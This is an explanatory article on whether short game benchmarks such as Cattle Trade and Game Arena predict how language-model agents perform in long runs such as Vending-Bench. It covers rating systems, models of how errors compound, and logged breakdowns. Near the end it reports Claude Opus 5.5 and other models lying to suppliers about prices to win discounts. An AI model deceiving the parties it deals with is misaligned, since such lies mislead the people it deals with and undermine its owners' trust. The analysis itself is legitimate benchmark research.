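# Do short games predict how well language-model agents handle long strategic tasks?

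## Short games, long runs and the question of prediction

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, picks an action, sees the result and picks again. Most actions are calls to tools that do things like send an e-mail, run code or place a bid. Companies already use agents for bounded jobs in programming and customer service. They would also like to know which model can handle strategic work that runs for days or thousands of steps, where early choices shape later ones, but testing that directly is slow and expensive. Games are cheap to run, produce a clear winner and can be repeated thousands of times, so much of the evidence about models' strategic skill comes from games that end quickly. It is an open empirical question whether the models that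 win those games are also the better choice for long tasks.

The software around the model, called the harness, turns the state of the game or business into text, supplies the tools, rejects illegal actions and controls how much of the past the model sees again. These choices can change a score substantially, so a score reflects the model and the harness together. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, had agents run a simulated software start-up for 500 days. With the same models, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse in two commercial coding harnesses than in the paper's own minimal one.

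### One trade and one day

In an arena, agents play against each other and receive ratings based on the results. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) builds an arena from the card game Kuhhandel. Four agents collect sets of four animal cards, which they get through auctions or by challenging an opponent who holds the same kind of animal.

In one such challenge, with numbers from the paper's example prompt, an agent holds two cows, and Player 1, who also holds two, wants them and has laid three money cards face down. The harness sends the agent a page of text showing its hand, the animals on the table, how many money cards each opponent holds (but not their values), the last ten or so events, and the agent's notes, which can run to about 300 tokens. A token is a unit of text that models read and write, roughly three quarters of an English word.

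The agent has cards worth 50, 10, 10, 0 and 0. It can accept the three cards unseen and hand over its cows, or it can counter with cards of its own. If it counters, the players swap their offers, and whoever offered more gets the cows. The zero cards are for bluffing, since a face-down offer worth nothing looks the same as one worth 150 coins. The bluff works if the agent accepts and fails if it counters with ten coins. The winner here completes the set of four cows, worth 800 points. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of those sets. The exchange takes three model calls unless the offers tie, and a whole game lasts 50 to 60 turns.

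*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a long business simulation that gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. Each morning the agent is told what customers bought and whether any e-mail has come in. If a wholesaler has replied with a price list, for example, the agent checks its cash and stock and writes back with product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. In one run, a model ordered 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each after noting that 46 were left and that it sold six or seven a day, more at weekends. The timing was sound because the remaining stock would last about a week and deliveries take a few days.

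Next the agent instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a person on site, to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Each tool moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. When the agent has nothing more to do, it calls a tool that waits until the next morning, and the simulator calculates sales from prices, weekday, season, weather and product variety. The machine costs a fixed $2 a day.

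*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, has the agent run the business for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day, so one day is no longer than a short game. The run is long because it has 365 days, and each starts with the stock, cash and unanswered e-mails left from the day before.

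### How arenas turn results into ratings

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs an arena with chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had every pair of models play 40 games and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This statistical model gives each player one number, the rating, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two ratings. On the customary Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for human chess players, the formula is

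P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's rating minus B's. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came out at 1325 and o3 at 1009, so D is 316, 10^(−0.79) is 0.162, and the predicted score is 1/1.162, or 86%. Over 40 games that makes about 34 points, with a draw counting half. Fitting the model means searching for the ratings under which all the observed results together are most probable. Elo's original method works step by step instead: after each game the winner takes points from the loser, more of them if the result was a surprise.

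Adding 200 to every model's rating would change no prediction, so the researchers could set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. A rating measures only how well a model does against a particular field, so to estimate how good the chess is, the researchers had to add Stockfish, a chess engine, at several known levels of strength. For poker, the measure is the average number of big blinds (the larger forced bet) that a model wins per 100 hands. This rewards heavy wins over weak opponents, so Grok 4 placed third of ten despite having a winning record against only three of the other nine.

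For games with teams or more than two players, many arenas use TrueSkill, a rating system that tracks an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty around it. *TextArena* (2025) describes a collection of text games, which *Skill Issue* (2026) counts at more than 100. Every model there starts with a skill estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, and the system adjusts both after each match. The uncertainty shrinks as a model plays more games. In Cattle Trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a margin of ±4.9 after only 14 games, while models with about 50 games were mostly near ±3.

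### Four ways to measure a run

A short episode is one game or negotiation that ends within minutes or a few dozen decisions. A long run is one continuous task that takes hundreds to thousands of decisions, or days to weeks, and in which earlier choices shape later ones. Run length is measured in several units, and *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) warns that "long horizon" can refer to quite different quantities. An agent can also make a short task look long by retrying and taking unnecessary steps.

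Two more tests illustrate the range of tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-part jobs at a computer's command line. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has them manage a football club and stops the clock whenever a decision is due.

| Task | Decisions | Tokens | Simulated time | Real time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle Trade, one game | 50–60 turns | 15,000–275,000 written | none | – | Müller and Müller |
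| Command-line job | 239 steps | 9.8 million | none | 89 minutes | *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* |
| Vending machine, first version | up to 2,000 messages | about 25 million | up to 222 days | 5–10 hours | Backlund and Petersson |
| Vending machine, second version | 3,000–6,000 messages | 60–100 million written | 1 year | – | Andon Labs |
| Football club | 340–400 stops | 24–194 million | 20 years | 4 and 10 hours for the two people who finished | Wang and colleagues |

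The football club task covers by far the most simulated time, but it has fewer decision stops than the first vending machine task has messages (one stop can include many tool calls). The command-line task uses nearly ten million tokens but takes only an hour and a half. Token use also depends on the model playing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost 19 times as much per game of Cattle Trade as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and both finished near the top.

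Even figures in the same unit are counted differently. The football total includes text that the model rereads from a cache, while the second vending-machine figure covers only output. In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) gave 2,000 turns for the second version, while his company's page gives 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The figures probably differ because one turn includes both a call and its reply. His chart showed 175 turns or fewer for each of the other benchmarks it listed, but he made it with Claude and had not surveyed the field.

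Müller and Müller call their game "long-horizon". Dividing tokens per game by tokens per call gives roughly 185 model calls for each player, which is more than a few dozen. But each game ends in one session and the next starts from scratch, so it belongs at the upper end of the short episodes.

### What it would mean to predict

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the task that the test stands in for. An entrance exam has it if applicants with better marks go on to do better in their studies. For rankings the usual yardstick is rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Spearman's version uses the difference d between a model's two ranks, and for n models without ties it is

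ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A short game might rank five hypothetical models from 1 to 5. If the first and second models swap places in the long run, and the fourth and fifth do too, the squared rank differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. If the winner of the game finishes last in the long run while the other four keep their order, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0. With so few models, a high ρ can also arise by chance, since two random rankings of five have a ρ of 0.8 or higher once in 15 times.

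The correlation depends on the choice of models as much as on the formula. A pool that mixes very weak and very strong models easily gives a high correlation, since nearly any test can separate them, but this is little help to someone choosing among the top three. Noise in the long-run results lowers the correlation. Each model in the poker arena played about 180,000 hands, whereas Chen and colleagues ran each model only three times. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one of those runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If repeating the long runs would change the ranking, no short test can match it closely.

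"Does the short score predict the long run?" also runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Order.** Do the models that rank higher in the short game rank higher in the long run? Rank correlation answers this, and it is the only part that an arena rating addresses directly.
- **Level.** How well will a given model do in absolute terms? A perfect forecast of the order can go with a poor one here. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the leaderboard in September 2026, averaged about $15,500.
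- **Kind of failure.** Do the mistakes in the game resemble the ones that sink a long run? Some weak models in Cattle Trade bid more money than they have. That may foreshadow insolvency in a business, or long runs may break in ways that no card game can show. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) takes up a related problem by varying how long a task has to be and tracking how the mix of failures changes.

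The last question matters most in practice to anyone who deploys an agent. A spending limit protects against an agent that overspends, but not against one that stops acting.

### Two starting positions

One position is that general capability drives every score. Reading rules correctly, doing arithmetic, tracking who holds what and guessing what the other side wants are useful both in a card game and in running a company, and a long run is a sequence of short decisions. A better model should then be better nearly everywhere, which would make a short game a fair proxy for a long task. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues lean toward this view when they call the capabilities in their games "directly applicable to real-world decision-making", with supply-chain planning among the examples. Müller and Müller found that their ranking of seven models in a cattle-auction game broadly matched Chatbot Arena,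 an unrelated leaderboard based on human votes about chat answers.

Chen and colleagues also provide evidence for this side. They cut their start-up simulation from 500 days to 50, and every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with. If a model cannot run the company for 50 days, the length of the run may not be needed to explain its failure over 500. The result is weaker than it looks, because the company starts without customers and much of its spending pays back only weeks later, so a profit by day 50 may be hard for anyone.

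General capability also doesn't easily explain why the short tests disagree with one another. Model strength in Game Arena was "not consistent across games", and Gemini 3 Pro Preview led at chess but lost money at poker. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came second among the language models in Cattle Trade, but it ranked last among those that Müller and Müller looked up in the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of other benchmarks. Different settings partly explain that mismatch, since the models played Cattle Trade at low reasoning effort and several of the index scores were obtained at other settings.

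The opposing view is that long runs require abilities that short games never exercise. Backlund and Petersson built their simulation around this idea: every sub-task is easy, so if agents still fail, the difficulty should lie in staying coherent over the whole run. The design of arenas provides a good argument for this view. Poker in Game Arena resets both players' chips after every hand, so a loss in one hand doesn't reduce the chips available in the next. The harness also shows the model the full text of all earlier hands in the 100-hand session, so the model doesn't need its own memory of them. These choices are sensible for measuring single decisions, but they remove much of what makes running a business hard. FM-Bench does nearly the opposite. Each stop starts a new conversation, in which the agent has a digest of the current situation, records it can look up, and the notebook it wrote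 itself. Some decisions also arise only in long runs, such as when to stop paying for facilities that take years to earn back their cost.

A lower score on a longer task does not establish that length was the cause, because longer tasks tend to differ in other ways too. *Benchmarking the Residual* proposes separating these effects by running the same agent on short, checkable stages that start from fixed points in the long task, then comparing its actual long-run result with the one expected from its stage scores. Models with equal stage scores should finish about level if general capability alone explains long-run results, but some will finish far apart if long runs require separate abilities. The comparison needs a rule for calculating the expected result from the stage scores, and the simplest candidate is that small chances of error compound from step to step.

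## How small errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, no step affects the chances of the next, and one wrong step spoils the whole run. Two clean steps in a row then have probability p × p, and a clean run of n steps has probability

P(clean run) = p^n

Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the run length that the agent reaches with that success rate:

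n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Take two hypothetical agents. One makes an error every thousand steps on average, the other every ten thousand.

| p | Clean over 50 steps | Clean over 4,000 steps | Run length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 1.8% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 67.0% | 6,931 steps |

One game of Cattle Trade takes roughly 50 steps, and a simulated year with the vending machine can take 4,000. Over 50 steps, the two agents' success rates differ by about four percentage points. Over 4,000, one agent nearly always fails and the other succeeds two times in three.

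In this model, a short game always ranks the agents correctly if they play it enough times, because an agent with a higher p does better at every length. But that can take many games. Over 40 games, the weaker agent makes two errors on average, and in about one in seven sets of 40 it makes none. Wins and losses are even less informative than error counts, because an agent can make an error and still beat a weak opponent.

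When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the run length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that gains that look negligible on a short test can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. The same formula also has a pessimistic reading. They note that their assumptions (constant, independent step accuracy and no self-correction) resemble those in a 2023 slide deck by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both readings depend on these assumptions, and the paper's experiments show that step accuracy does not stay constant.

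### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models the plan and all the knowledge the task required. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

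Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Either the growing amount of text or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy still dropped in smaller models, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy fell further, even in the very large models. Since the researchers decided where the errors went, this is good evidence that errors cause more errors.

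The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models "thought", meaning they wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. This is reassuring for current agents, which usually reason before they act. However, the measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number, even to a wrong total. Thinking stopped old errors from causing new ones but left the old ones in the total.

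A separate test measured how many additions a thinking model can do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, these figures would correspond to one error in roughly 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps. On a 50-step version, the three would score about 99%, 97% and 91%, so GPT-5 would lead Gemini by only eight percentage points despite managing about eighteen times as many additions. These are 2025 models, and performance in a single response is weak evidence of performance over many turns.

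As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of the altered-history experiment on newer frontier models. In the closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, processed a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it had to number a new record, add two integers, copy some text and flag the record if its code had come up before. The error rate for flagging rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its accuracy at addition stayed roughly stable.

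So this agent had no single p. Late in the run, it mostly erred by missing repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier and by flagging new records as old. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder late in the run than early on. Running a 50-step test many times would not reveal these long-gap misses, because the test is too short to contain a repeat from 150 or 300 steps earlier.

Serval also changed one number in the history, making the model's count ten too high at around step 100. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the correct count, the model's count was right again within two steps in all 20 runs.

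Logs from working agents provide similar but less clear evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, an older coding agent that ran on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that hard tasks cause both first and later failures, so some of this gap would exist even if errors had no effect on later edits. *World Model Science* (2026) reports that agents' errors in a retail setting came in larger bursts than independent errors with the same average rate would. A two-state model, in which the next state depends on the current one, accounted for more of the pattern.

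*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail. Deleting failed attempts from the history is an obvious remedy, but the paper points out that this also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

### Steps that succeed together

Dependence between steps can also make long runs go better than p^n predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on subtasks that require calls to simulated web services, both singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a 35% pass rate on the longest chains, but it passed 72.7% of them. For all models together, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains with tasks that no model could pass.

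Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones its result depends on, and a typical successful run needed 14 calls for a chain of 20, so the true n was below 20. Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that success is correlated within a run, because an agent that copes with the early part of a system tends to cope with the rest. In a hypothetical case, half of all runs start from a correct understanding of the system and never fail, while the other half fail on 10% of subtasks. The average success rate per subtask is 95%, so the formula gives a 36% chance of completing a chain of 20, but the actual chance is 56%.

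The results also test whether longer tasks spread the models further apart. With one weak model excluded, the gap between best and worst grew from 8 points on single subtasks to 22 on the longest chains, as predicted. However, the longest chains came from only eleven simulated systems, and the models' uncertainty ranges all overlapped. On a log-odds scale, which corrects for scores bunching near 100%, the models did not spread out at all when the weak one was included.

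Repeating the tasks separated the models much more clearly. Across all tasks, the models solved between 85% and 92% at least once in five attempts, but between 42% and 86% all five times. For someone choosing an agent from short tests, how often it fails at tasks it can do may be more informative than its best result.

### A half-life for agents

The same idea appears in a debate about data from METR, a research organisation that estimates models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that it completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. The 50% time horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25%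 chance of completing a two-day task, since it has to get through both days. The horizon for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of it.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the two-parameter curve METR had used. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which all have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The curve fitted human data less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would leave them at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the pooled data may mix people of different ability, which by itself flattens the curve.

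Jacob Hilton's reply, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, notes that a longer task has more subtasks and is also more likely to include a very hard one. In his model, success depends only on the hardest subtask. The task gets a number of random draws proportional to its length, each representing a difficulty, and the agent gets a number proportional to its ability. The agent succeeds if it has the highest draw. Its chance of success is ability/(ability + length), which is the Bradley-Terry formula behind arena ratings, with the task as the opponent. Hilton acknowledged that Ord's model ignores recovery from small errors and that his own ignores failures on easier subtasks. Ord answered that he saw the constant rate as a null hypothesis and expected another model to outperform it eventually.

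In February 2026 he gave it up. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time, λ sets the scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when k = 1 and declines during the task when k is below 1. k was estimated at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.37, the formula gives humans a 22% success rate on the 12-hour tasks, close to what METR observed. The next table shows the horizons the three models imply for an agent, as fractions of its 50% horizon.

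| Model | Success at twice the 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 25% | 0.32 | 1/69 |
| Hardest subtask | 33% | 0.25 | 1/99 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 35% | 0.15 | about 1/1,160 |

The models give similar predictions at middling success rates but very different ones at 99%, the reliability that much useful work would require. The data aren't enough to tell which model is right at that level, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

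A k below 1 can occur even if an agent doesn't become more reliable the longer it works, because METR's success rates compare different tasks and don't record when in a run an agent went wrong. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easier ones, and the failure rate will appear to decline even if it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Differences in difficulty also explain how his declining rate can be compatible with the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues measured when they had the model repeat one kind of step within a single run.

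### More rules or a longer run?

Hilton points out that long tasks are also harder. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to vary length alone. In their Mystery Grid, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 board on which letters have hidden effects on its score or energy. One letter, for example, gives points only near the edge of the board. The agent experiments, takes notes and then submits a rule for what each letter does. The researchers varied the number of letters from one to five, put no limit on exploration and tested the model GLM-4.5. Each correct rule earns 20 points, and the normalised score is the percentage of available points earned.

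| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.37 | 7.03 | 5.62 |
| Points before normalising | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Luo and colleagues take the first row to suggest that task length, more than the difficulty of single rules, could be the main bottleneck. The second row, which follows from their scoring formula, makes this hard to accept. From two rules to five, the agent earned the same number of points, and the score fell only because the maximum went up. The figures are exactly what 32 runs per setting would give if the agent found 11 rules in total with one letter on the board and nine in every other setting. A difference between 11 and 9 could easily be chance.

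The result still needs explaining, because an agent that found each rule with the same probability would earn more points when there were more rules to find. The agent may settle on one idea and stop looking, or the extra letters may make each experiment harder to interpret. But this design can't separate these explanations from an effect of length, because additional letters bring in rules of different difficulty and the runs didn't grow in proportion. An unlabelled row of the results, which appears to give the number of tool calls, rises from 46 with one rule to 84 with three and then barely changes.

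Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating length, because it keeps the rules fixed and changes the number of exploratory steps. On the grid, GLM-4.5 got its best score, 7.30, with 125 steps and scored 6.56 with 150. More steps didn't reliably improve scores, but scores fell nowhere near as sharply as in the first experiment.

### Recovery and ruin

So far one error has meant failure, but most mistakes in running a business are not like that. An agent that orders too little stock loses some sales and can order again. Let f be the chance per step that an agent on track goes off it, and r the chance per step that an agent off track gets back. Over a long run the two flows balance, so that f times the share of time on track equals r times the share of time off track. Solving for the first share gives

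share of time on track = r / (f + r)

The agent with p = 0.999 has f = 0.001. If it takes 20 steps on average to notice and repair a mistake, r = 0.05 and it is on track 98% of the time. If it could not repair mistakes, it would have a 1.8% chance of still being on track after 4,000 steps.

Suppose the better agent, with f = 0.0001, is slow to notice its rare mistakes and takes 2,000 steps on average to recover, so r is 0.0005. At step 50 it has a 99.5% chance of being on track, compared with 98.2% for the other agent. By step 4,000 its chance has fallen to 85%, while the other agent's is still 98%. A 50-step game would rank the two agents in the wrong order for the long task, however many times they played it, because slow recovery does little damage in 50 steps.

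It is hard to say how common such agents are. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard for them to correct on their own. If this is right, f and r could both fall as models improve.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a very low r. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. In the 95 failed runs they analysed, the original error typically came less than a fifth of the way in. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In most of those runs no agent acted on the evidence,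 and when one did, its response never removed the faulty state. These results don't establish that r is zero, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any that recovered and succeeded. Another limitation is that the annotator was a language model, Claude.

The harness can supply some of the correction that the model lacks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The system splits the task into single moves and chooses each one by a vote among several model calls. If each vote is wrong once in a thousand and the first answer to reach three votes wins, a step goes wrong only about once in 100 million, even if all wrong votes agree. Voting works this well only if the errors are independent and the task, unlike a price negotiation, divides into small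 steps with a clear right answer.

An agent cannot recover from some mistakes. Suppose the first agent, with f = 0.001 and r = 0.05, also has a 0.005 chance of going bankrupt in each step it spends off track. About one mistake in eleven then leads to bankruptcy. While the agent survives, it is on track about 98% of the time, as before, but its chance of surviving is only 70% over 4,000 steps and 49% over 8,000. That chance keeps falling as the run continues, even though the share of time on track levels off. Doubling the recovery rate would raise survival over 4,000 steps to 83%, because the agent would spend less time off track. Wang and colleagues get a larger effect from the same three-state model with much higher error rates. In their version, raising r from 0 to 0.25 lifts survival over 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

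Bankruptcy also makes a single agent's results vary widely between runs. Of two runs with the same f, r and risk of ruin, one can end with a healthy company and the other with nothing, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in the start-up simulation.

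## Breakdown, inactivity and strategy drift in simulated businesses

The recovery model treats all off-track agents alike, but agents in simulated businesses go off track in different ways, each of which leaves different traces.

Coherence loss is a breakdown in which an agent's actions no longer fit its situation or its own earlier decisions. It usually starts suddenly, and readers of the log can often identify the message where it began. Counting actions may miss it, because an agent can keep sending e-mails after it has broken down.

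The agent gradually becomes inactive, checking on the business less often and letting days pass. A monthly count of tool calls shows this without anyone reading the log, but someone still has to judge how much attention the business needs.

Strategy drift is a gradual move away from the stated goal or a sound plan that the evidence doesn't justify. A drifting agent can remain as active as before, so researchers compare its actions with a reference, such as the stated goal, a run without outside pressure or the rules in its own notes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. An agent can also fail to adapt when conditions change, and keep a bad policy long after the evidence shows that it is bad.

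### The first vending machine

In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each on the original Vending-Bench. They scored each run by net worth, which was cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods. Each model saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could store anything older in a notebook or database. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. One person also played for five hours.

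| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. It increased its net worth in three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four, so the better choice depended on whether a buyer cared more about the average or about avoiding a loss. The human's total is hard to compare with either model's because it covers only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest run reached 222.

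Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. A wholesaler's confirmation e-mail gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent sent the sub-agent to stock the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent found no goods in storage and reported an error. To recover, the agent only had to wait for the arrival e-mail or check the storage again.

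In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent instead treated the error as a system failure. It also misread the rules as ending the business after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. By its own count, the business had lost $24 and still had $476. From then on, it replied to every prompt to continue that the business was dead.

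Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to him every day with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it would use a tool instead of calling one, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

Recovery was possible but slow. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure around message 245. More than 800 messages later, it detected that the delivery e-mail was dated after its attempt to restock, and it resumed selling.

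Average tool use also fell for every model in these runs, most clearly after about 120 days. This was partly because some runs had already ended, but o3-mini also went through long stretches in which it did little except wait for the next day. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting. They found no sign that breakdowns happened when the model's memory filled up.

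Many of these failures appeared early. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after eight days on average, and four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within a few days, so a test of two simulated weeks would have caught both. But the test would have had to let the agent keep acting on its mistake without interruption, whereas a card game moves to the next turn however the agent interpreted the last one. The misread delivery was a minor error that became damaging because the agent built on it over hundreds of messages.

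### A harder year with fewer collapses

*Vending-Bench 2* fixes the length at one simulated year, so making more calls per day no longer reduces the number of days an agent gets through. The agent again starts with $500 but is now scored only on its final bank balance. Unsold goods add nothing to the score, so it makes sense to run down the stock in the last weeks.

The daily routine of ordering, restocking and pricing is much the same as in the first version, but more can go wrong at each step. Some wholesalers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, in which the deal gets worse after the buyer has shown interest, so the agent has to haggle or look elsewhere. It also has to deal with late deliveries, refund demands and the closure of suppliers it has relied on. A run still ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

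The next table shows the standings in late September 2026. Seven of the results come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, with five runs per model. The results for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with six runs per model.

| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
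| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | ± $787 |

The margins give indirect evidence about breakdowns. Suppose one run in five collapses and ends with nothing, while the other four each end with the same amount x. The average is 0.8x and its standard error is 0.2x, a quarter of the average. Any spread among the four good runs would make the standard error larger. No margin in the table exceeds 19% of the average. If these margins are standard errors, or anything wider, none of the seven models had a run that ended near zero. In 2025 even the best model had a run with no sales, and a full year like that would end with nothing, since the daily fee alone uses up $500 in 250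 days.

A breakdown late in the year, after the agent had earned most of its money, would not show up this way. But Andon Labs also reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year. Together, these findings suggest that early collapse and long idle spells have become rare among the strongest models on this task. Better models probably explain only part of this change, because the second version also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders.

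Weaker models still fail outright. Grok 4.3 ended the year with an average of $35, less than a tenth of its starting money. Later releases don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. The other trait Andon Labs finds in the top models is skill at buying cheaply, through persistent negotiation or better suppliers. So the differences near the top seem to come more from commercial judgement than from staying functional. That judgement could still improve a lot, since GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could.

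Models still make small factual errors. They misremember prices so often that Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Even by this strict test, all three of the newer models lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had just refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model told a competing wholesaler that it was paying $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price.

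This kind of lying isn't strategy drift, because the system prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success and the lie served that goal. An owner might still consider it a serious failure, even though it raises the score.

### Suppliers that believe too much

The matched price illustrates a criticism by Chen and colleagues, who argue that suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward an agent's unrealistic verbal promises because a language model writes their replies. An agent might then earn money by persuading another model, which would be weak evidence that it can run a business. In their own start-up simulation, explicit rules produce almost all outcomes. For example, a customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum that customer accepts at the given price, whatever the agent says about it.

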